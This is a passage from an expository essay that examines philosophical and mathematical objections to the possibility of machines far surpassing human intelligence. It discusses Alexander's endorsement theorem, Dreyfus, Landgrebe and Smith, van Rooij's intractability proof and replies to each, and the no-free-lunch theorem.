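In the fifth step, the parent already carries a full description of D, and von Neumann accepted that a description of a machine is as complex as the machine, so the parent only appears to make something more complicated than itself. Somebody or something has to supply the description, and he pointed out that accidents can do so. If a random change alters the part of the description that covers D, the machine builds a modified offspring and passes on the altered description. A change to A, B or C will usually make the line sterile. Most accidents would do harm, but natural selection can keep the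 few that help. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Indiana University, argues that this was his real subject. Crystals copy themselves without becoming more complex, and he wanted to find the least complexity at which evolution can begin.

Von Neumann's design removes one reason for thinking that a maker must exceed its product. Machine A never changes, yet it can build any machine described to it, just as a printing press can print books that no printer could have written. Von Neumann said only that machines above a threshold of complexity can produce offspring more complex than themselves, and he was not talking about intelligence in particular. It could still be true that nobody can write the description of a machine more intelligent than themselves.

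### Alexander's theorem

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to support this claim. Its agents are much simpler than people or computers. Each is a set of true statements that the agent "knows". If the agent knows A and knows "if A then B", it also knows B. It is mechanical, meaning that a Turing machine could list everything it knows. Alexander compares such an agent to an intelligent system shut in an empty room with nothing to do for eternity except state theorems.

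He measures an agent's intelligence by the ordinals it can recognise. To write ordinals down, he uses programs that print other programs:

- The program "End" stops without printing anything. It stands for 0.
- A program that prints "End" stands for 1, and a program that prints that program stands for 2.
- A program that prints all the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, for ever, stands for omega.

A program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints does, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those it prints. It can be very hard to tell whether a complicated program stands for an ordinal. Alexander conjectures that each new way of reaching higher ordinals takes more intelligence than the ones before. He therefore defines an agent's level as the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs the agent knows to stand for ordinals. An agent that recognised only the programs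 for 0 and 1 would have level 2, and one that recognised those for all the finite numbers, but no others, would have level omega. He compares the measure to an IQ score, which also reduces something complicated to a single value.

Call the designer Ann and her product Bob. Alexander assumes that Ann knows Bob's code, so that she can write programs listing what Bob knows, and that she knows everything Bob knows to be true. He describes this by saying that Ann "totally endorses" Bob. The proof then takes five steps:

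1. Since Ann knows Bob's code, she has a program, P, that lists exactly the programs Bob knows to stand for ordinals.
2. Since she knows that Bob is truthful, she knows that every program on the list really does stand for an ordinal.
3. She also knows the general rule that a program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints does. So she knows that P stands for an ordinal.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those on Bob's list. By definition, that is Bob's level.
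5. Ann's level is greater than every ordinal she recognises, and she recognises Bob's level. So her level is higher than his.

If Bob's level is omega, for instance, Ann recognises a program for omega, so her own level is at least omega + 1. The proof is short and, given its assumptions, correct. It resembles Lucas's argument in that a thinker who fully understands a machine goes one step beyond it, but here the thinker may also be a machine.

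Now suppose that Bob designs Carol, Carol designs Dave, and so on, with each totally endorsing the next. Their intelligence levels must fall with each design. Although ordinals increase without end, every descending sequence of them is finite. The first step down from omega, for example, lands on some finite number, perhaps a million, after which at most a million steps remain. The chain of designs must therefore end. Alexander points out that this conclusion holds even for readers who reject his measure of intelligence, because it mentions only endorsement.

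The fact that the chain must end does little by itself to weaken Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion does not need infinitely many generations, and the chain could last for a trillion. The single-step result, that a designer who totally endorses its product must outrank it, would be a serious objection if it applied to all design. No ultraintelligent machine could then design a better one, and by the same reasoning people could not have designed the first ultraintelligent machine.

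### What designers know about their products

Alexander thinks that real design is roughly like that. A designer presumably knows the code of what it designs, and a designer that wants a highly intelligent product should make one that believes no mathematical falsehoods. He quotes Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". To apply the theorem to real systems, he imagines ordering them to state every fact they know in a certain formal language and then cutting off their senses. He grants that some might refuse, or say that 1 = 0 out of spite. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not "a foregone conclusion" once machines are sufficiently advanced.

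One difficulty is that his agents have unlimited time. Ann and Bob score equally on the measure even if Ann needs a thousand years to reach a result that Bob reaches in a second. Samuel knew the code of his checkers program and, with unlimited time and paper, could have worked out every move it would ever make, but it still beat him. An idealised agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is very close to the assumption that Turing had called a fallacy. So a machine could have a lower level than its designer and still far surpass the designer at every activity that people have time to carry out.

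The assumption about truthfulness is even harder to meet. A maker can want a product to be truthful without knowing that it is, and programmers constantly release programs they have not proved correct. Developers who train a language model have its complete code, but they know that it makes false statements. Turing allowed for something similar in 1950, when he wrote that engineers might build a working machine by methods so experimental that they could not satisfactorily describe how it works.

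Von Neumann's self-copying machine shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. Suppose that an agent of Alexander's kind builds an exact copy of itself. The copy has the same level as the original, so by the theorem the original cannot totally endorse it. If it did, its level would have to be higher than the copy's. (Alexander cites an earlier result by the logician William Reinhardt that amounts to the same thing, that no such agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.) But the agent can still make the copy, as long as it does not also know that the copy is truthful.

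An agent can even build its superior. Alexander proves that every agent's level is an ordinal that some program stands for, although the agent itself does not recognise that program. Suppose that an agent, Ann, correctly guesses which program this is, and builds a successor that knows everything she knows and also believes that this program stands for an ordinal. Everything the successor believes is true, and its level is higher than hers. She could not have known this when she built it, and a wrong guess would have given the successor a false belief. The theorem therefore rules out designing something of a higher level only when the designer has complete knowledge that it is sound. A machine so cautious that it built only what it could totally endorse would never build its equal.

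Evolution is the clearest case of production without knowledge. It produced Newton with no knowledge of mathematics, let alone knowledge that his mathematics was true. Alexander's theorem does not apply to natural selection, because natural selection is not a designer in his sense. The theorem also does not apply to people who imitate natural selection, or who build a simple learner and leave it to learn.

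Alexander anticipates part of this reply. A product may keep learning after its designer has finished with it, but at any given moment it has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the designer what they were and apply the theorem again. The comparison is then with a designer who has been given the product's observations, so this doesn't rule out the product surpassing the original designer by learning.

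Alexander himself describes another way around the theorem. Two systems could design a third together, each writing half the code and keeping its half secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so neither would totally endorse the product, and the theorem does not rule out that it is more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which says that asexual reproduction alone cannot produce an infinite chain of organisms. The exception may be more important than he suggests, because few engineers in a large firm could describe the whole product in detail, even though they don't usually keep secrets from one another.

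The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the same assumption about knowledge without the mathematics. He argued that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers answered that copying a brain would not require this, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Engineers already use these methods to produce many systems they could not have written by hand.

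### Bringsjord's classes of machine

In *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Selmer Bringsjord argued for a firmer limit on what machines can create, based on what they can compute. Ordinary computers, however fast, belong to the class of Turing machines. A higher class contains imaginary machines that can compute more, such as infinite-time machines that could solve the halting problem. As Chalmers summarises the main argument, no machine in the Turing class can ever create one in the higher class, so if people start with ordinary artificial intelligence, it and all its successors will remain in the Turing class, and vastly superhuman intelligence will never arrive.

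The last step works only if vastly superhuman intelligence has to belong to the higher class. Chalmers saw no reason to believe this. If people are in the Turing class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human being is near the top of the class. A designer can therefore make something far more intelligent than itself that still belongs to the same class.

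Chalmers also thought a Turing-class machine might be able to create one of a higher class. The theory of computation limits what a machine can do with its own resources and with digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an ordinary computer might still control equipment that uses them to build a new kind of machine. If engineers could build such a machine by following a finite set of instructions, some ordinary program could print those instructions, because for any finite text there is a program that prints it. Finding that program might take luck or a great many experiments.

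In a secondary argument, Bringsjord put people in the higher class and artificial intelligence in the Turing class, which would mean that machines could never even equal their makers. Chalmers replied that the paper gave no argument for putting people in the higher class, and that even if they belonged there, engineers might be able to give a machine the same powers.

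## The claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned by a machine

Other critics hold that machines will not reach the level of an ordinary person, let alone surpass it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on how people think, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith based theirs on the limits of mathematical models, and Iris van Rooij and her colleagues based theirs on the difficulty of learning by example. If any of them is right, Chalmers's first premise is doubtful, and Good's 1962 plan fails before it reaches the baby Newton. But Good's definition does not require a machine to think or behave like a person. To refute the existence premise, each argument would also have to rule out machines that surpass people by other means.

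### Dreyfus on what programs leave out

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, issued Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, the year Good published his definition. According to Brey (2001), RAND had recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon had written programs that played chess and proved theorems in logic, and in 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

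Dreyfus reported that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated language is. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found that early success on easy tasks had been followed by very little progress. Work on pattern recognition had started late, without any easy successes, and had soon stalled as well. He concluded that people avoid the problems that had stopped the programs, rather than solving them, because humans process information differently.

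Dreyfus's clearest example came from chess. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that the player's dim awareness of the rest of the board, which he called fringe consciousness, had made one part of it look interesting. This let the player "zero in" on the rook before "counting out" the possibilities one by one. A program could only count out, and in chess the possibilities multiply too fast for that. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next six turns.

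People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor details at first. They had classed eight of its twelve permitted operations as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus objected that they had done this sorting before the programming started, and that the sorting was the part that took insight.

Dreyfus borrowed an example about language from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for children, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. A computer would need to know the sizes of things and countless other facts, and he thought the idea of giving it a universal encyclopedia was absurd. Dreyfus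 added that people leave a phrase as vague as the situation allows, an ability he called ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close if a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or keeping within a mile if one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos.

Dreyfus thought that recognising patterns often takes all of these abilities together. A person can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by thinking of a typical one, without being able to list any features that all Cézannes share. He contrasted such people with patients who, after a brain injury, could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides. These patients, who could not cope with everyday life, reminded him of digital computers.

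### Dreyfus's case for a permanent limit

Dreyfus knew that a few bad years did not prove progress would stop. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, since the brain presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. He considered this useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He also admitted that he could not set a limit on how closely clever programs might approximate human results. He therefore looked for the limit in the information a computer can receive.

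Someone who bets on horses can usually get by with each horse's age, jockey and past results. But on a particular day it may matter that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that its jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and nobody could list all such facts in advance. A program that checked every one would never finish, and a program that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus saw a similar difficulty in planning. A program needs a standard for picking out the essential facts, and if a second program supplies that standard, it needs one too. He also saw a circle in language, because each word gets its meaning from a context made up of other words, whose meanings depend on the context as well, so a program that had to fix every meaning before it could fix any could not start.

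These arguments establish less than Dreyfus wanted. The program may get a race wrong because it had no information about the fight, but people miss such things too, and Dreyfus himself thought that a program restricted to the standard facts might do better than an average tipster. The circle is a problem only for a program that has to interpret the words one at a time. Another program could guess roughly at all of them, then adjust the guesses until they fit together, much as people solve crosswords.

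Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, made a more general complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of treating an inability to imagine how one algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. This is a fair criticism of the argument from the toy box. Neither Bar-Hillel nor Dreyfus could think of a program that would understand the sentence, but language models now routinely interpret such sentences.

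### Rules and trained networks

Most of the programs that Dreyfus criticised followed rules that programmers had written down. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later contrasted this approach with one that simulated neurons and took learning rather than problem solving as its model of intelligence. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting many connection strengths until its outputs improve, without giving it a list of essential operations. The network may come to respond to what matters in a problem even though nobody has specified what that is. A network that processes language can also let every word in a passage influence how it treats "pen", without searching an encyclopedia. This effect is much like that of fringe consciousness. Dreyfus's objections to explicit rules, lists of features and hand-made shortcuts therefore do not apply to networks.

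Some of Dreyfus's other claims do apply to today's networks. He said that digital computers in general lacked the human forms of information processing, and these networks run on digital computers. He also denied that machines could avoid the problem by learning, because he thought that learning a language requires those same human abilities. He used an example from Wittgenstein in which a teacher points at a table and says "brown". A child who knows no language cannot tell whether the word refers to the colour, the shape or the table itself, so Dreyfus concluded that the child must already share some of the teacher's goals and interests. Some networks now learn to use words well from text alone, which is strong evidence against his argument as a claim about performance. A follower of Dreyfus can still say that these networks do not understand the words.

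Dreyfus's remarks about needs are harder to answer. He thought that people often discover what they want only when something satisfies them, so a programmer cannot supply their goals as data. Engineers need some measure of success to train a network. They can partly solve this problem by asking people which of two answers they prefer, since people can often choose without being able to define a good answer. But a network trained this way depends on other people's judgment of what is satisfactory, and a critic could argue that it would be poor at finding problems worth solving.

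Even if Dreyfus was right about digital computers, he did not rule out Good's machine. He wrote that further progress in the most difficult areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. The machine that Good described in 1965, with a vast number of artificial neurons working at once and connected by radio, might have counted as one. Dreyfus also allowed that a digital computer might process the same information as people "in their own way", and left it to experiment to show how far this could go. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by counting out possible moves, at about 200 million positions a second. So even if Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, a machine could win by playing differently.

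### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Dreyfus thought that simulating a brain was possible in principle and hopeless in practice. Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, reject it in principle too. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they argue that mathematics itself rules out artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a machine that matches human intelligence in general and not just at one task. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

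1. Artificial intelligence applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and this requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, and still less one with greater intelligence.

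Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Modelling a complex system by averages loses information, and the system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A fair die is a simple system, because its long-run averages describe it well and no throw depends on earlier ones. Conversation is complex, because the average of a thousand conversations describes any one of them poorly, and a reply may depend on a remark made an hour earlier. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of conversations could be adequate for training a machine to converse.

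They also reject approximate models, because the errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, a discrepancy of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity being measured in about 20 seconds. They point out that nobody can compute turbulent flow this way, although turbulence is one of the simplest complex systems and far less complicated than a brain.

### Rapaport's replies

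Rapaport's main objection concerns the word "cannot" in the fourth step, which may mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but their evidence supports only the first. They examine existing methods and find them inadequate, and they often write of "known" or "existing" mathematics. When they consider future discoveries, they say that the advance needed would be greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. People before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

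Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion with the impossibility of perpetual motion, and they give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. A perpetual motion machine would break a known physical law, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. But Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only reasons to think the task so difficult that it might as well be impossible. Those reasons concern what is practically impossible with present mathematics. They deserve some weight, since scientists have struggled with turbulence for well over a century, but they cannot justify the word "never" in the book's title.

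Rapaport also denies that the model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that a machine with an inadequate model of language might miss a pun or give a routine answer to a cry for help, but people do both. Rapaport adds that a model is often useful because it leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would be worse off than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure.

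The same point answers much of the worry about exponential errors, which ruin a simulation's forecasts but don't necessarily make its behaviour unrealistic. Nobody can predict the weather in London on a given day next year, yet a good simulation of the atmosphere can run for a simulated year and still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an emulation of Newton's brain might soon diverge from what Newton would have written but still write good physics. Chalmers's argument for copying a brain requires only that the copy have this kind of ability, not that it reproduce the original's exact behaviour.

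The third step, that emulation is the only way, matters most for Good. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process, or copying how it works inside, from simulating it, or getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list of names by different procedures. He thinks most researchers want only the results, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Dreyfus had mocked his opponents by saying that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon. Rapaport reverses the joke, saying that Landgrebe and Smith are like people who think that a ladder is the only way to the moon and that no ladder could be long enough.

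If the third step is false, Landgrebe and Smith have at most ruled out copying a brain, and a machine could surpass people without being a copy. But they also argue that any machine acting in the world, copy or not, would have to cope with the complex systems that fill it, including people. Rapaport answers that people have to cope with these systems too, and manage with incomplete knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people succeed because they are complex systems themselves. They would then have to explain what a complex system can do that a machine cannot, and Rapaport suspects that the answer would be some mysterious power of living things.

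One of their more specific claims already looks wrong. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. In July 2023 Rapaport said that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way. He did not think that it understood the conversations. He also doubted that statistical learning alone would ever be enough, and wanted to combine it with older methods of reasoning with explicit symbols.

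### Intractable problems

Rapaport asked for a proof, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, so some program could do it, but they claim that finding such a program by learning from examples is intractable. They do not claim that a machine with a human-like mind is logically impossible.

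Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube, and intractable if no method can. Suppose one method takes n³ steps for a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. At size 10 they take about the same time, 1,000 steps against 1,024. At size 100 the first takes a million steps, which takes a thousandth of a second on a computer doing a billion steps a second. The second would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Better hardware hardly helps the second method, because a computer a million times faster could handle a problem only about 20 units larger in the same time.

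Proving outright that a problem is intractable is very hard, so researchers usually prove that it is at least as hard as other problems they already believe to be intractable. Many of these are problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find, such as fitting a school's lessons into its rooms and hours without a clash. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

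### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine by machine learning. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a source, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations. The difficulty depends on n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation.

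Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easy. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including one not yet invented, and a suitable program certainly exists. The program only has to do slightly better than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them would be human-like in each situation, choosing at random gives a human-like response 5% of the time. The margin above chance may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If the margin is 1 divided by n², for example, a success rate of 5.01% is enough at n = 100. The method also does not have to find such a program every time it runs.

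The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The cases could hardly be further apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result in 2022 from which it follows that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

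1. Suppose that some method, M, solves Dr Ingenia's task quickly.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle. Give M the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. M produces a program. Test the program on fresh strings. Since M may fail on some runs, repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, some short program can predict the labels, so the first case holds. If it does not, the second case almost certainly holds.
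5. This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So there is no such method as M.

They conclude that nobody is at all likely to build anything like a human mind within the next few decades, and they call the systems people do build "decoys". They say such a system may look human in casual use but will go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it hard enough. They also deny that engineers could succeed by modelling one ability at a time, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole. In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and warn against using them in place of human subjects.

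### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in what amounts to the second step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings and labels can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, and nothing in the proof connects them with what people do. A method might learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on the puzzle, in which case steps 3 to 5 do not follow.

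Van Rooij and colleagues could define M as a method that works whatever the source of the examples, and Guerzhoy says their appendix does so. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do. Computer scientists have believed this since the 1980s. It does not imply that human behaviour cannot be learned.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to other tasks to show how much it leaves out. The proof uses only one fact about human beings, that a computer could sample their behaviour quickly. One could therefore replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and prove in the same way that learning to label them is intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. One could even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, although a beginner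 could write a program to do this in a few minutes.

The theorem sets such a low standard of success that, if it applied to human behaviour as complex as that of ordinary life, no existing system should do even slightly better than chance. But a language model asked an ordinary question nearly always answers in sentences that a person might have written, while a random string of a hundred letters is almost never something a person would write. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the task may be feasible for trivially simple situations, and they could reply that ordinary questions are among these. The theorem cannot settle whether they are, because it describes how the difficulty grows but does not give the size at which the task becomes unmanageable. Their remark about exponentially many errors does not settle it either. If a situation takes 100 binary digits to describe, a program that fails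 in one situation in a million fails in more than 10²⁴ of them and is still right nearly all the time.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake with a familiar one about logic puzzles, which is to assume that a particular set of puzzles is hard because the general problem is. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether every condition in a list can be met at once. It is NP-hard in general, but if each condition mentions only two statements, a fast method always works. Showing that a particular set of puzzles is hard therefore requires looking at its structure. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves, which excludes most of the ways a source of examples could pair positions with moves.

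Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that is hard to learn. They note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Someone could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no method could learn to predict the encrypted text from the messages alone. Guerzhoy replies that this is hard only because the examples omit the key, and that such a case is of little interest. It would also be a poor example of a human advantage, since a person without the key could not predict the text either.

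A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would probably also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. A child's brain evidently has a bias that suits human behaviour, since children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find an equally good bias. He claims only that nobody has proved it impossible, not that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level machines to be inevitable.

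Even if somebody repaired the proof, the theorem would not apply to a program that learns chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, or to one that searches for mathematical proofs and checks each step. Dr Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something that a person might do, so a chess program that found a better move than any human player would find could count as having failed. The theorem would be a problem for machines that learn by imitating people, as language models do in the first stage of their training. It would also matter for activities such as teaching, negotiating and telling jokes, where success depends on how other people react. Good's definition includes those activities, so his machine would need some model of human behaviour. That model would have to be far better than the rough one people have of one another, but this is a lower standard than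 a faithful copy.

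## Whether a machine could far surpass humans at everything

Good's definition requires a machine to be far better than people at every intellectual activity, so a machine that only equalled them would not qualify. Some critics think this standard makes no sense, because intelligence is not a single quantity and no mind is good at everything. Others accept the standard but suspect that machines will reach a limit before they meet it.

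### Strict and weak readings of "all"

If "all" in Good's definition is read strictly, no machine can meet it, because no machine can far surpass a careful person at noughts and crosses. On a weaker reading, the machine must far surpass the best person at every activity where the best human performance leaves plenty of room for improvement, and at least equal people at the rest. A machine that always draws at noughts and crosses meets this weaker requirement for that game.

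How far a machine could surpass the best humans depends on the activity. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, had lost fewer than ten games in about forty years, so even a perfect program would not have beaten him often. Chess leaves much more room to improve on human play, and the best programs now beat the best players easily. In some activities a particular person sets the standard. Nobody can far surpass Jane Austen at writing like Jane Austen, for example, because any departure from her style counts as a fault.

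The weak reading could make the definition too easy to meet, because if people were already close to the limit at everything, a machine that merely equalled them would qualify. The definition is harder to meet only if performance far better than the best human's is possible in many activities, including important ones such as science and engineering. That such performance is possible is a claim about the world, and anyone who thinks the best humans are already near the limit denies it.

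### What counts as intellectual

The word "intellectual" needs as much care as the word "all". A writer in The Hinternet, an online magazine, argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible because people do countless things that a machine would know nothing about, such as speaking a private language that exists only in one couple's bedroom. In a follow-up essay, the writer accepted two criticisms. The first was that the machine need not already know every language, as long as it could learn one as a human linguist would. The second was that the original argument started from "any intellectual task" but then dropped the word "intellectual", and so included small boys saying "bow" instead of "cow" to annoy their mother.

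Both corrections help Good. He planned to educate his machine, so "can far surpass" presumably includes what it could learn to do. But the comparison needs a time limit, because a clerk with unlimited time and paper could eventually work through any procedure.

The writer still maintained that people do not want to perform intellectual tasks. They want fame, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong, and a task becomes purely intellectual only when somebody separates it from such motives. Good's definition compares how well the work is done, so a machine could surpass a mathematician without sharing her ambition, even though the writer may be right about motives. A harder case is an activity whose value depends on who performs it. A machine might write a better letter of condolence than a widow's oldest friend, but the letter would not come from that friend. It seems fair to reply that the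 friend's advantage is not intellectual. A defender of Good who uses this reply should list the intellectual activities before testing the machine, because otherwise he could exclude whatever it did badly.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, the engineer who created the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, whose best-known form David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. It states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of searching for an answer does better than any other, including random guessing. A similar result holds for prediction.

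Suppose that somebody tosses a coin three times. A program sees the first two results and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T), and here is how two simple rules do on them:

| Sequence | Predict the same as the last toss | Predict the opposite of the last toss |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | right | wrong |
| HHT | wrong | right |
| HTH | wrong | right |
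| HTT | right | wrong |
| THH | right | wrong |
| THT | wrong | right |
| TTH | wrong | right |
| TTT | right | wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight. Any other rule does equally well, because heads follows each opening pair in one sequence and tails follows it in another. But the tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, only HHH and TTT can occur, so the first rule is always right and the second always wrong.

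With longer sequences, the average is almost entirely over noise. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses. Programs less than 50 bits long can produce at most about 10¹⁵ of them, so no more than one sequence in 10¹⁵ has a pattern that simple. The problems people care about come from a much more orderly world, in which the Sun rises every day and electrons keep the same charge. A machine could far surpass people on all those problems and still match their overall average by doing very slightly worse on the far more numerous problems with no pattern.

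In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used coins to show how one method can be more general than another. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, it does about as well as the first program on the 73% coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it cannot detect that HTHTHTHT alternates, which a person sees at once. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess, at least for the kinds of sequence our world tends to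 produce.

If the argument from the theorem showed that no machine could be more intelligent than people overall, it would also show that people are no more intelligent than mice.

### Intelligence without a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people are much better at most other kinds of thinking. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, also rejected the idea that artificial intelligence is gradually advancing along a single line. He expected machines to remain brilliant in narrow areas and hopeless elsewhere, though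 he did not think general machine intelligence was impossible in principle.

Many pairs of minds have no overall ranking. Suppose that Ann scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for languages, while Bob scores 5 and 7. We cannot say who is cleverer without deciding how much each subject matters. But somebody who scored 50 for both would be cleverer than either of them, however much each subject mattered. Good's definition compares minds in this way, activity by activity, so it makes sense even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Including many activities makes the definition harder to satisfy, because the machine has to surpass humans at every one.

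Kelly thought that no single machine could far surpass humans at everything, because designers have to make trade-offs, and a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That is often true when resources are fixed, but Good's machine only has to beat people, not specialist machines, and it can be much larger than a brain. A smartphone takes worse pictures than a good camera, yet it does arithmetic faster than any desk calculator of the 1970s. A designer could also connect many specialists together. Bundy mentioned a "big switch" that sends each task to the right program, and said that most researchers consider it inadequate because people constantly combine different kinds of thinking. The specialists would therefore have to work together closely. Good had expected this in 1962, when he wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine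 or several would be a matter of definition.

### Minds and their surroundings

Chollet's other main argument was that intelligence develops to suit a particular body and environment. An octopus's intelligence is suited to living as an octopus, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. If brains alone could do more, he thought, people with extremely high IQs would already have extraordinary power over their circumstances.

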